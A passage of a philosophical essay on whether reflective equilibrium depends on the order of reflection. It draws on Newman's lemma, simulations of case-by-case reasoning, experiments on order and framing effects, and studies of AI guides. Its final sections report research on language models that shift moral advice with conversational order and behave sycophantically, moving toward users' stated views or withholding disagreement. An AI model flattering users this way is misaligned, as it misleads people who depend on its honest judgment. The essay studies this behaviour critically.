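The mathematician M. H. A. Newman proved a result in 1942 that tells us when order can't matter. Take any process that moves from state to state in steps, sometimes with a choice of next step. Newman's lemma concerns processes that meet two conditions:

- The process always stops.
- Whenever two different steps are possible from the same state, further steps can bring the two results back together.

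Every starting state then has exactly one endpoint, whatever choices anyone makes along the way.

To prove this by contradiction, suppose that some state could lead to more than one endpoint. From that state, we keep taking steps that leave more than one endpoint possible until there are no such steps left. Since the process always stops, we must reach a state that can still lead to more than one endpoint, but from which every next step leaves only one. Two of these next steps must then lead to different endpoints. But further steps can bring their results back to a common state, and from there the process goes on to an endpoint. Since only one endpoint was possible after each of the two steps, this endpoint must be the one that both lead to. This contradicts their leading to different endpoints, so no state can lead to more than one.

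Conversely, if a process always stops and each start has only one endpoint, any two first steps from the same state can lead to a common state, either at the endpoint or before it. So finding one state where two first steps can't lead to a common state is enough to show that some endpoints depend on the route.

In the promise example, the failure comes at the first step. From {a, b, c}, Ana can drop a and move to {b, c}, or drop b and move to {a, c}. Under the simplest rule, {b, c} leads only to {c}, and {a, c} leads nowhere else, so the two routes never meet. Reconsideration reunites them by adding a step from {c} to {a, c}. When surviving claims gain confidence, a state has to include Ana's confidence as well as her claims, because her next step depends on it. After she drops a, she holds b at 0.85 and c at 0.80, and from there she can reach only {b}, not the {c} from which reconsideration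 would have reunited the routes.

With the lemma, anyone analysing a formal model can compare the possible next steps at each state and check whether they come back together, instead of checking every order in which conflicts can come up. Ten conflicts can come up in more than 3.6 million orders. Some branches in Freivogel and Cacean's simulations rejoined in this way.

The condition that the process stops is also necessary. Suppose Ana wavers between a demanding principle of aid and a lenient one, and at any point may settle for good on the one she currently favors. Any two first steps can still lead to the same endpoint, because if she switches principles, she can switch back before settling. Yet she has two possible endpoints, and which one she reaches depends on when she stops wavering.

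### The objections from Bonevac and McPherson

Daniel Bonevac argued in 2004, drawing on belief revision theory, that the search for reflective equilibrium is path dependent. McPherson cites his discussion and adds that formal procedures that avoid path dependence typically have other objectionable features. The promise example shows why. Ana could keep order from affecting the outcome by dropping every claim involved in any conflict at the start, but she would then have no views about promises left. She could also fix her confidence in each claim in advance and use the stronger form of reconsideration. But then nothing she learned during reflection could change her confidence in any claim, so it is hard to see why she would reflect at all.

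McPherson directs his version of the objection at wide reflective equilibrium, an idealized state in which a person has considered every reasonable argument. He expects the idealization to be path dependent, because the order in which a person hears new arguments can substantially affect where they end up. If so, there may be no fact about what the person would believe in wide equilibrium, only facts about what they would believe after taking a particular route to it.

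He has two reasons to expect this. First, the number of possible sequences is enormous (twenty arguments can come in more than two quintillion orders), and he finds it very plausible that they would not all lead to the same theory, or even to similar ones. Second, he points to experiments in which people's moral evaluations depended on which of two cases they considered first. Rawls can't simply set these effects aside, because his account depends on how a person's actual psychology would develop under reflection.

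The number of possible sequences is weak evidence by itself that people will reach different endpoints. Under the stronger form of reconsideration with fixed confidence, Ana would reach the same endpoint whatever order she heard the conflicts in, however many there were. McPherson needs the further claim that people's paths don't converge. A defender of Rawls could reply that they should, because a person in wide equilibrium has heard everything, and a late argument can undo the effects of an early one. The version of the promise example in which claims gain confidence is a counterexample to this reply, because Ana hears about the same two conflicts on both routes and still reaches different endpoints.

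Some arguments also change how a person makes later repairs. McPherson describes the psychologist Joshua Greene's argument, based on empirical work, that typical deontological judgments (roughly, judgments that some acts are wrong even when they produce better results) are rationalizations after the fact. McPherson thinks the argument is unsound but reasonable, so wide reflection has to include it. Someone who accepted it would stop treating their deontological judgments as evidence. A person who heard it first might adopt a consequentialist principle with little resistance, but after years of using those judgments to reject consequentialist principles, they might reject Greene's argument too. In belief revision terms, the argument changes the selection function, and whether the person accepts it depends on the selection function they already have.

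McPherson also objects that Rawls puts almost no limits on what counts as a repair. He imagines Joe, who responds to a conflict in his judgments about capital punishment by forming an unrelated belief about the moral value of art, and who endorses this response on reflection. On Rawls's account, any adjustment that a person reflectively endorses may count as legitimate, including Joe's. An AI guide might also accept Joe's adjustment if its only check were to ask whether he was happy with it.

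Defenders of reflective equilibrium can answer part of this. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, discuss the related complaint that the account is uninformative because it has people resolve conflicts however they judge best. They agree that an account of justification should rule some things out, but reply that more detailed versions do specify how to adjust commitments. They think such an account can leave the question of which moral intuitions deserve trust to background theories about the reliability of intuitions, rather than settling it in advance. The person then has to include those theories in their reflection.

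Beisbart and Brun also avoid calling reflective equilibrium a method, because they don't want to suggest that it is a recipe for inquiry. The process can instead be a reconstruction of how someone could have reached a justified state through a series of adjustments. This makes the order of steps less important to whether a view is justified, but a guide still needs some rule for what to do next. The reconstruction also doesn't show that the person could have reached only one justified state.

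### Reflection one case at a time

Baumgaertner and Lassiter built a model in which people come across cases gradually, as philosophers do when somebody thinks of a new thought experiment. Agents in the model start with a principle and consider one case at a time. Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept them as falling under the principle, some with an intuition that the agent should reject them, and others with no intuition. If there is no conflict, the agent classifies the case and moves on. If the intuition and the principle disagree, the agent has four options:

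- Ignore the intuition and follow the principle.
- Postpone the case and return to it later.
- Change the principle.
- Change the tolerance of the principle, which is how far a case may differ from the standard example and still fall under it.

A case is a string of yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the largest share of features that can differ from the central case for the principle to still apply. Suppose Ana's principle about when she may break a promise uses four features: whether someone's safety is at stake, whether the promise is minor, whether the other person would understand, and whether she can warn them. Her central case is missing dinner to take a stranger to hospital, when her host would understand but she can't warn him (YYYN). With a tolerance of 0.25, the principle also covers any case that differs in one feature.

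The guide now asks whether she may skip dinner because she is tired, if the host would understand and she has phoned ahead. This case is NYYY. Intuitively she may, but the case differs from her central case in two features, so the principle excludes it. Changing the central case to either YYYY or NYYN would include it, and the two changes are equally small. Each resulting principle covers five cases, but they share only two. A random choice between two equally small repairs therefore affects how she judges many later cases.

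Order matters too, because once agents have accepted or rejected a case, they never reopen that verdict, and any later change to the principle has to respect it. Suppose the guide has another case for Ana, in which she would miss dinner to take the stranger to hospital, but the host would not understand and she can't warn him (YYNN). She has no intuition about it. When a conflict arises, she always tries to change the central case, and she keeps her tolerance at 0.25.

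If the guide asks about the unforgiving host first, her principle covers the case and she accepts it. When she then meets the case in which she is tired, she can't change her principle to include it without reversing a verdict, because no central case is within one feature of both. Under the model's rules, she postpones the new case, then discards her intuition about it and rejects it. If the guide asks about being tired first, she changes her central case and accepts that case. Both possible new principles exclude the case of the unforgiving host, so she rejects it. The two orders give her opposite verdicts on both cases. In the first order, her verdict on a case about which she had no intuition overrides her intuition about the other.

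Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations used cases with five features, which gives 32 cases and 128 possible equilibria, excluding the trivial ones in which the agent accepts or rejects everything. If all 128 were equally likely, two agents would reach the same one by chance less than 1% of the time. Each run had ten agents who never communicated, so a run could end with anywhere from one to ten different equilibria. The agents differed in how they usually responded to conflicts. "Rule-changers" mostly changed the central case, "tolerance-changers" mostly changed the tolerance, and "randos" picked one of the four responses at random. A rule-changer with a disposition of 94%, for example, changed the central case 94% of the time and used each of the other responses 2% of the time. The simulations varied this disposition from 90% to 100%, and the share of cases with intuitions from 2% to 100%.

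| What the ten agents had in common | Result |
|---|---|
| Very little | On average, close to ten different equilibria |
| Starting principle | Fewer equilibria, but more as the share of cases with intuitions grew |
| Starting principle and a ranking of which features matter most | Only slightly fewer |
| Starting principle, ranking, usual response to conflicts, share of cases with intuitions, and order of cases | Few equilibria for rule-changers and tolerance-changers, most for randos |

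The starting principle made the largest difference. Averaged over the other settings, the best result for agents who started with different principles was worse than the worst result for agents who started with the same one. But Baumgaertner and Lassiter report that even agents with the same principle, the same intuitions and the same order of cases could diverge, because they made different choices when they met a conflict, and each choice affected later ones. In most runs, the final principles did not substantially overlap, even when the agents had started with the same principle and seen the cases in the same order.

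Although the paper is about agreement between people, agents who share every starting condition are equivalent to one person repeating the same session with no memory of it, so these runs also bear on intrapersonal convergence. When the order of cases is the same, the remaining differences come from chance in how the agent responds to a conflict. A small amount of this randomness was enough to make agents diverge, and different orders made them diverge further.

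Tolerance-changers agreed more often than rule-changers, mainly because they could reach fewer equilibria. Someone who never changes the central case can reach only four, one for each level of tolerance. Such agreement isn't always desirable, because a tolerance-changer who began with a strict principle and then met several cases that seemed wrong to accept could become so strict that they accepted no cases, not even their own central case.

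The rule against reopening verdicts makes these results hard to apply to real people. Baumgaertner and Lassiter say they chose assumptions that make equilibrium easier to reach, so that whatever fails in their model should also fail in less ideal conditions. The rule does help each agent reach an equilibrium, because agents can't keep revisiting the same verdicts. But it also prevents the kind of reconsideration that brought Ana's two routes together in the promise example, so it probably makes agents disagree more. Baumgaertner and Lassiter acknowledge that a procedure that makes agents settle also makes it harder for them to settle in the same place, but that without one they may never settle. The real Ana had no intuition about the unforgiving host, so she would probably withdraw that verdict if it later conflicted with something she felt sure about.

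In every comparison, agents with more intuitions diverged more, although one might expect firm views about many cases to make a person less dependent on the route. Baumgaertner and Lassiter explain that each intuition adds a possible conflict, and so another possible choice. They also tried patterned intuitions, which favored accepting only cases with a certain feature and rejecting only cases without it. This reduced the number of equilibria when agents had intuitions about 2% of cases, but made no noticeable difference once the share reached 10%.

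A likely reason is that the agents had no principle that fitted the pattern. There are more than four billion ways to accept or reject 32 cases, and the model's principles allow only 128 of them, apart from the two trivial ones. None of the 128 sorts cases by a single feature, and even the closest gets ten of the 32 cases wrong. Agents with more intuitions had to choose more often which ones to give up. A person who could adopt the principle "accept every case with this feature" would have had no such choices to make, so the effect of case order also depends on which principles the person can think of or the guide proposes.

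## How the order and wording of questions change people's judgments

In the promise example, order determined which conflicts Ana had to repair, but her initial view of each case was fixed. Experiments suggest that real people's judgments are less steady. People's approval of an act can depend on which case they considered just before (an order effect) or on the wording of the same facts (a framing effect).

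### Experiments on order

In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave people dilemmas in which one group or another would die, and varied the order. When a series contained only one kind of dilemma, order changed the pattern of answers. In two other series, with different dilemmas, order had no major effect.

Haidt and Baron found a clearer effect in the same year. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2016) describes their experiment, in which Nick sells Kathy a car and hides the fact that it may soon break down. Participants rated how immoral this was if Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Of those who started with the stranger, 88% thought that deceiving a friend was worse than deceiving a stranger, compared with 66% of those who started with the friend.

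Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether such results only show that people without philosophical training are careless. They compared professional philosophers with two groups of non-philosophers and found order effects of similar size in all three. In a larger follow-up study, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), they questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

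Each participant rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, presented in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was always Switch, which matches the bystander case in Freivogel's trolley example. The other was either Push, which resembles his bridge case, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path.

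| Case | Mean rating when first | Mean rating when second | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

The effect size d is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Participants who saw Switch first rated it as mildly good on average, while those who had just judged Push or Drop rated it as slightly bad.

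Order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the two cases. When Switch came first, 24% of participants gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%.

### Why Push changes judgments of Switch more than the reverse

Judging Push first made Switch seem a good deal worse, but judging Switch first had much less effect on Push. Other experiments found the same asymmetry. In a study by Lanteri and colleagues, reported by Demaree-Cotton, 94% of participants found turning the trolley acceptable when they considered that case first, compared with 78% when they first considered pushing a man off a footbridge. The share who found pushing acceptable hardly changed (48% when it came first and 46% when it came second).

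Psychologists have offered several explanations. One, from Schwitzgebel and Cushman, is that ratings of Switch are labile, meaning that people tend to match them to the case they judged first. Someone who has condemned Push sees that Switch also kills one person to save five, and condemns it to be consistent. Someone who has approved of Switch feels the same pressure to approve of Push, but reacts too strongly against pushing to do so.

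Wiegmann and Waldmann attribute the order effect to ambiguity about what causes what. As Demaree-Cotton summarises their view, an earlier case changes people's judgment of a later one only if the later one's causal structure is ambiguous. Turning the trolley can look like steering a threat away from five people or like sending it towards one. Reading Push first, in which a man is pushed in front of a trolley, may draw attention to the second description. Push itself is harder to see in two ways.

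Another possibility is that the emotional shock of Push carries over to Switch. This can't explain every order effect, because *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann, 2023) reports order effects without emotional engagement.

These explanations lead to different predictions about Ana's session. If people adjust weak judgments to fit strong ones, her firm view about the pond should affect her hesitant view about the holiday more than the reverse. If the cause is ambiguity, her confidence should matter less than whether the guide's first case suggests a new way to see the next one.

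### Learning from the earlier case

An order effect isn't necessarily a mistake. A person who judges Switch after Push has thought about one more case than a person who judges Switch first, and may have learned something from it. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, therefore divide order effects into two kinds:

- An updating effect appears when researchers ask for a judgment partway through, so that people in different groups have seen different cases by the time they answer.
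- A genuine ordering effect appears when everyone has seen the same cases before answering, and the order still makes a difference.

Horne and Livengood argue that an updating effect does not by itself show that a judgment is unreliable. Such judgments may be unreliable for other reasons, but people who learn from experience will naturally answer differently before and after an informative case. They also point out that order affects memory, perception and testimony, so rejecting every judgment sensitive to order would rule out far too much.

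The changes in the ratings of Switch are updating effects, so they could reflect learning. Learning is less plausible for the philosophers, because 77% of them already knew both the trolley problem and the main principle philosophers use to explain it. They probably didn't learn a new consideration from Push, though it could have reminded them of one.

An updating effect also needn't lead to path dependence. Suppose Push gives Ana a good reason to think worse of Switch. If she sees Push second, she can still revise her earlier judgment of Switch. Both orders would then lead to the same view, and her ratings of Switch would differ only because, in one order, researchers recorded her rating before she had seen Push. The more relevant evidence is therefore what people believe after they have seen all the cases.

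### Whether order changes principles

Schwitzgebel and Cushman ended both of their studies by asking participants about general principles. The best known was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine explains why someone might condemn Push and accept Switch.

In 2012, 62% of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they saw the side-effect cases first, and 46% if they saw the means cases first. Demaree-Cotton's table of the results shows another shift of 16 percentage points, this time on luck and punishment. Of the philosophers who first saw a case in which someone's conduct luckily did no harm, 29% said that people who do the same thing but have different outcomes by chance should receive different punishments, compared with 45% of those who first saw the unlucky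 case. Order had no such effect on philosophers' views about whether killing someone is worse than letting someone die.

These shifts matter more for path dependence than the changed ratings do. A principle applies to cases the person hasn't seen yet, so early questions that change which principle a person adopts also affect their judgments in the rest of the session.

But the result for double effect did not replicate. In 2015, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when Switch came first and 62% when it came second. The confidence interval for the difference excludes an effect as large as the one in 2012. Among non-philosophers, the difference was in the opposite direction from the prediction, with 51% endorsing the doctrine when Switch came first and 58% when it came second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had no explanation for this.

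The two studies differed in ways that might matter. In 2015, participants answered two questions about disasters between the trolley cases and the principles, and half were instructed to reflect. Only 66 philosophers were in the condition closest to the original study, too few to show whether the earlier result holds there. But if two unrelated questions were enough to remove the effect, it would be unlikely to last through a long session with a guide.

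The choice of case had a more lasting influence. The doctrine of double effect treats Push and Drop alike because both use a person's death as a means. Yet 60% of non-philosophers who had seen Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who had seen Drop, even though the disaster questions came in between. Philosophers showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which could be chance. A likely reason Push increased support is that it feels much worse than Switch, partly because it involves physical contact, and people use double effect to explain the difference. So a guide that illustrates a principle with a vivid case may lead people to accept it because of a feature that is irrelevant to the principle.

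### Gains, losses and other changes of wording

The standard example of a framing effect is Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. A disease will kill 600 people unless someone intervenes. One program will save 200 people for certain, and another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people choose the certain program. But most people choose the gamble when the same outcomes are described as 400 people dying for certain, or a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. In the original study, 72% chose the certain program under the first wording and 22% under the second.

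Philosophers show the effect as well. In a version of the problem in the 2015 study, 79% of them chose the gamble when it was worded in terms of deaths and 32% when it was worded in terms of lives saved. One defence of these answers is that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain program better in that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should produce the same pattern in the second problem a participant saw, but answers to the second problem moved towards those typical of the wording in the first.

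*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments on gain and loss wording, with 49,564 participants. When different people saw each wording, the average effect size was 0.50. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and an estimate that corrected for this was 0.22. If people split evenly overall on a yes-or-no question, an effect size of 0.50 corresponds to roughly 61% saying yes under one wording and 39% under the other. An effect size of 0.22 corresponds to about 55% and 45%.

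About 85% of the results in the meta-analysis came from the disease problem or modified versions of it, and the rest came from more varied scenarios. The average therefore mainly reflects choices between a certainty and a gamble. Petrinovich and O'Neill also found strong effects when they described the same act as either killing or saving, while keeping who would live or die the same.

The effect of wording is harder to study for acts and omissions, since taking a drowning person's life vest and failing to offer them one are different behaviors, not two descriptions of the same one. But a guide can present either first, and Demaree-Cotton's table shows that the order affects whether people treat them as morally equal. In the 2012 study, 38% of philosophers rated the two equally when the act came first and 25% when the omission did. The effect was reversed in a similar pair of cases about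 oxygen, which 17% rated equally when the act came first and 29% when the omission did. A guide therefore couldn't correct for order with a simple rule such as always starting with the omission.

Changing the agent from "Jim" to "you" also has large effects. Tobia and colleagues asked whether the agent must shoot one captive to save the others. Among non-philosophers, 53% said yes when the agent was Jim, but only 19% did when it was "you". Philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 9% saying yes for Jim and 36% for "you". Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is a pure framing effect, because people know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about Jim's.

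The wording of a question can also affect people's answers. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, people who read 15 short scenarios were more likely to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". These words differ in meaning, so the answers may be consistent. But an AI guide could misrepresent a person's view if they called an act inappropriate and it recorded that they would forbid it.

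### How many judgments survive a change of order or wording

Demaree-Cotton argues that the effects of order and wording are too small to make moral intuitions unreliable. In Haidt and Baron's car experiment, 88% of people gave a certain answer in one order and 66% in the other. From this 22-point difference, she infers that about 78% of people would have given the same answer in either order. Across the significant effects in her survey, an average of 80% of judgments would stay the same. She leaves out the experiments that found no effect, which would have raised the average.

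McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups does not equal the chance that a random person's judgment depends on the frame. In the car experiment, for example, the 22-point difference is a net figure, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. At one extreme, all of the 12% who saw no difference in the first order would have seen one in the second. Then 34% would have changed the other way, and 46% of judgments would have depended on the order. The survival rate could therefore be anywhere from 54% to 78%, ignoring sampling error.

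Even an 80% chance that a judgment will stay the same when the order or wording changes is less reassuring for a whole session than for a single question. If each of ten answers had that chance, two would change on average. If the chances were independent, all ten would stay the same only about 11% of the time. They may not be independent, since some people may be much more susceptible than others. Demaree-Cotton notes that existing experiments can't show whether a fifth of everyone's judgments are unstable or a fifth of people are unstable all the time.

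She also thinks that the experiments exaggerate the problem for ordinary morality. They mostly concern strange dilemmas with no obvious answer, and research outside ethics suggests that framing has less effect on strongly held attitudes. That seems right for judgments such as the wrongness of torturing a child. But a guide spends much of its time on cases where the person's commitments conflict, and people often feel unsure about those. In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) argue, in reply to the philosopher Joshua May, that framing effects would be a problem even if they affected only a minority of judgments.

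### Whether expertise, delay or reflection helps

Some philosophers have hoped that their training would protect them from the effects of question order and wording. Their argument, known as the expertise defense, is that experiments on laypeople tell us little about professional philosophers' judgments. As Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* notes, this defense was easy to test, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman's studies were an early attempt.

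In the 2015 study, philosophers who already knew the trolley problem showed order effects at least as large as those of other philosophers. The same was true of those who considered themselves experts on it and those who said their opinion had been stable before the study. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases equally when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The ethicists' larger shift could be due to chance, but it does not support the expertise defense.

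Half the participants were also told to reflect, and were encouraged to weigh arguments on both sides and to imagine different versions and descriptions of each case. They had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent about twice as long on the trolley cases as the other participants and were less likely overall to rate the two cases equally (39% versus 54%). Reflection therefore changed their answers, but it did not detectably reduce the effects of order or wording.

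Even in the reflection group, the median time for the first trolley case was only 98 seconds. The result is therefore good evidence against relying on a prompt such as "take a moment to think about it", but much weaker evidence about weeks of reflection. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they would not expect the order of the cases to change whether Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known papers on the trolley problem, considers them equivalent. But they say nobody had yet found the level of expertise at which the effects shrink.

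### Considered judgments as a filter

Defenders of reflective equilibrium can reply that the method has always started from considered judgments, not quick reactions to surprising cases. In *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology*, Lenman (2015) holds that the most important feature of these judgments is their stability under reflection. He thinks that if Ana learns her judgments depend on how a question is framed, she should pay attention to this and look for a view she is prepared to keep across the framings.

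This is a sensible standard, but a guide needs a way to apply it. Asking people whether their views are stable doesn't seem to work, since philosophers who said theirs were stable were no less susceptible to these effects. Asking the same question again in different words is better, but in the disaster problems, people's second answers moved towards the first framing they had seen. Someone could therefore pass a test of stability because they remember their earlier answer and want to be consistent with it.

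The filter can also affect the endpoint. In Freivogel's trolley example, the judgment about the bystander at the switch conflicted with the principle against killing one person to save five. Experiments suggest that this judgment is the most sensitive to order, so a strict filter would remove it. The principle accounts for the two remaining judgments, about the judge and the bridge. A person who started with only those two could adopt the principle and score the maximum on every measure in the model, because the filter had removed the main evidence against it.

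In Lenman's less mechanical version, he imagines learning that he disapproves of someone cycling to work only because a hypnotist has trained him to feel disgust at the word "often". He would then withdraw the judgment. But he still cares about children after learning that this concern has an evolutionary explanation. An order effect is harder to deal with than hypnosis. Ana can learn that she condemned Switch because Push came first, but if she had seen Switch first, that order would have influenced her too. Neither order is neutral, so she can't recover her real judgment just by subtracting the influence of the order she saw.

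She might do better to ask why she cares about the difference between the cases. In *Intuitions about moral relevance*, Dabbagh reports that an earlier study found no framing effect on people's intuitions about which features of a case matter morally. If that result holds up, a guide could use such intuitions to check an unstable verdict. But they might not determine the verdict, since two people can agree that the number of people affected and physical contact both matter but disagree about how much.

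### From a changed answer to a different endpoint

These experiments show that the order and wording of questions affect people's answers, and sometimes the principles they endorse soon afterwards. None of the experiments followed people until their views stopped changing. A changed answer leads to a different endpoint only if several other things also happen.

The change in Ana's judgment has to last until she settles on a principle. It may not, for example if she condemns Switch at the start of a session but would approve of it again ten minutes later. Some changes do seem to last. Horne and Livengood discuss experiments in which Horne and colleagues asked people how strongly they agreed with a moral principle, then had them judge a dilemma that conflicted with it, and later asked about the principle again. A single counterexample made people revise the principle, and the revision persisted.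 But people may have been learning from a good counterexample, which would have the same effect in any order.

Ana also has to build on the changed judgment, by adopting a principle that fits it or giving up a commitment that conflicts with it. The 2015 results suggest that people often don't do this. Order had a large effect on whether people rated the trolley cases equally, but no comparable effect on which principles they endorsed.

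Finally, the change lasts only if the rest of the session doesn't undo it. As in the promise example, reconsidering early judgments may remove the effect of order, unless confidence in a principle has already grown too high.

Each of these conditions reduces the number of people affected. As an invented example, if order changed a judgment for 20% of people, half of them built a principle on that judgment, and half of those kept the principle, the endpoint would change for 5% of people. That is the effect of one choice of order, and a real session contains many. A guide may also affect the probability of each step, because it can summarise an early answer as settled, propose a principle that fits it, or return to it later.

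## How the AI guide steers the path

In the experiments on order and wording, researchers fixed the questions in advance. An AI guide chooses its questions during the session, partly in response to what the person has just said. If the order of two cases changes one of Ana's early answers, the guide may then ask her about different cases. Small effects therefore have more chances to grow in a guided session than in an experiment with fixed questions.

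### What the guide controls

After Ana hesitates over the £3,000 holiday, the guide could next ask whether it matters that the child is far away, or whether it matters that other people could help instead. She will probably look for a principle that uses whichever feature the guide mentions.

Which conflict the guide reports first can change the endpoint, as it did in the promise example. If the guide never reports a conflict, Ana may keep two inconsistent claims and believe she has finished.

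The guide may also leave out a repair. For the conflict about the pond and the holiday, it might tell Ana that she can either give up the holiday or accept that she may leave the child in the pond, without mentioning the third repair, which is to deny that the two cases are alike. Many people would prefer that one. Ana could think of it herself, but a missing option is harder to notice than a bad argument.

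If the guide does list the third repair, it has to choose how to describe it. Ana is more likely to accept "you have special duties to people in front of you" than "you may let a child die because she is far away", although both could introduce the same principle.

The guide's summary can even determine whether there is a conflict. If the guide records Ana's hesitant answer about the holiday as her view, that view conflicts with the demanding principle of aid, and she has to revise one or the other. If the guide records that she is unsure, there is no conflict yet, and she may adopt the principle.

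In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) doubts that a Socratic AI could be completely open about values, because something has to determine which questions and objections it raises.

Even wording that seems neutral may favour one kind of answer. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three models reason about 1,200 moral scenarios in four steps. Another model then scored each step by dividing 100 points among five ethical theories. The instructions for the four steps avoided words such as "duties" and "consequences". Yet utilitarianism became the leading theory for all three models at the third step, which told them to evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives. None had favoured it in the first two steps. Huang and colleagues suggest that the phrase may have prompted the models to weigh costs and benefits.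 The lead was small, since utilitarianism received about 28 points, compared with 20 in an even split. But a guide that regularly asks people to consider "all perspectives" might push many of them slightly in the same direction.

### Whether a guide's advice depends on order

A guide chooses repairs partly based on which claims it finds more plausible. If its judgments change with the order of the conversation, the repairs it suggests may change too. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this on a large scale.

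Half of the 200 dilemmas came from everyday life, and half were higher-risk situations that an AI agent might face. Each had one reason for an action and one reason against it. In one, a person with a small budget asks whether to buy supplies for a charity event from a shop whose cheap goods come from sweatshops. A simulated user described the dilemma, gave both reasons and then asked, "So what do I do?"

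The conversations varied in four ways:

- The reason for the action came before or after the reason against it.
- Both reasons came in one message, or each came in its own turn.
- The user said they thought they should do it, said they thought they should not, or gave no view.
- The user added nothing, a relevant new fact or an irrelevant remark. The new fact and the remark each also had a version in capital letters.

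That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 60 versions of each dilemma. Running every version of the 200 dilemmas on four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro) produced 48,000 conversations.

The models' answers were open-ended, so Gemini 3.1 Pro also served as a judge and rated each recommendation on a nine-step scale from −1 (definitely do not do it) to 1 (definitely do it). Two people rated a sample of 50 questions for each model. The judge gave exactly the same rating as the humans 86% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 94% of the time. Some apparent changes may therefore be errors by the judge, although a one-step disagreement would usually not turn a yes into a no.

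| Change to the conversation | Effect on the final recommendation |
|---|---|
| Reversing the two reasons | Flipped between yes and no in 13–22% of cases |
| Spreading the reasons over two turns | Flipped in 10–24% of cases |
| Adding the user's view | Moved towards it by an average of 2–6.5% of the scale in three models, with no significant effect on Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Adding an irrelevant remark | Negligible |
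| Adding a relevant new fact | Moved by up to 0.66 points in everyday dilemmas, on a scale 2 points long |

The models were right to ignore remarks about the weather and respond to facts that mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 responded least to these facts, and in the AI-agent dilemmas its judgment hardly changed when a new fact favoured the action.

Not every flip in the table is an effect of order. Tennant and colleagues used one sampling seed per model, with settings that reduce random variation but don't eliminate it. The flip rates therefore don't show how often a recommendation would have changed if they had rerun the same conversation.

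The average shift is better evidence. When the reasons came in separate turns, the later one weighed more in all four models. The odds of a recommendation above any given point on the scale were about 1.5 to 1.7 times as high when the reason for acting came last. When both reasons came in one message, order had no significant average effect. This difference matters because guided reflection usually takes many turns.

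Tennant and colleagues argue that a model whose verdict depends on such features reasons badly, just as a model that gave 4 for 3 + 1 and 5 for 1 + 3 would be bad at arithmetic. This comparison seems too strong for close cases. They deliberately chose dilemmas about which reasonable people could disagree, and if two options are about equally good, someone can choose either without making a mistake. The flips would still be a problem in a guide, because Ana would assume that the recommendation came from weighing the reasons when the order had decided between the options.

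The study also differs from guided reflection. The users were scripted and couldn't object or change their minds, and no conversation lasted more than five turns. The models gave advice on a single decision and did not help anyone revise a set of principles. All three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

### How the user's view influences the guide

Sycophancy is AI researchers' term for a model's tendency to agree with its user. To test for it, Tennant and colleagues had the model begin some conversations by asking what the user thought. The user then gave a view and asked for the model's. On average, the model's recommendations shifted by up to 6.5% of the length of the scale used to measure them, but some shifted by as much as three-quarters of the scale.

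The models sometimes adjusted their reasons as well as their verdicts, which Tennant and colleagues call moral deliberative sycophancy. In one response, a model wrote that the constraints of the situation would "absolve" the user of guilt about sweatshops. Such language was most common just after the user stated a view. But it also appeared when the user had stated none, so deference to the user's view can't explain all of it.

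Sycophancy can also mean saying less. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgments of online posts with their replies to the people who wrote them. In their replies, the models tended to agree or take no position. A guide that behaved this way might notice a conflict in Ana's views and tell her only that her position was understandable. She would then have no reason to revise it, and her endpoint would be closer to where she began.

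How far a model moves toward a user's position may depend on how much it disagrees with the user. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then reminded each model of its answer and presented an argument for a different position. When that position was one or two points away, the models closed 30–50% of the gap on average. When it was at least four points away, they closed only 7–24%. The difference was significant in five of the eight models. Argument quality did not explain the difference, and the pattern mostly disappeared for factual questions.

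If guides behave similarly, two people could have very different sessions with the same model. It would readily accommodate someone whose views are close to its own and be more resistant to someone whose views are distant. A user might also move the guide further through a series of small steps than by stating a distant view at once, but this is only a guess, because the distance experiment used one argument at a time.

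### How the guide's earlier answers carry over

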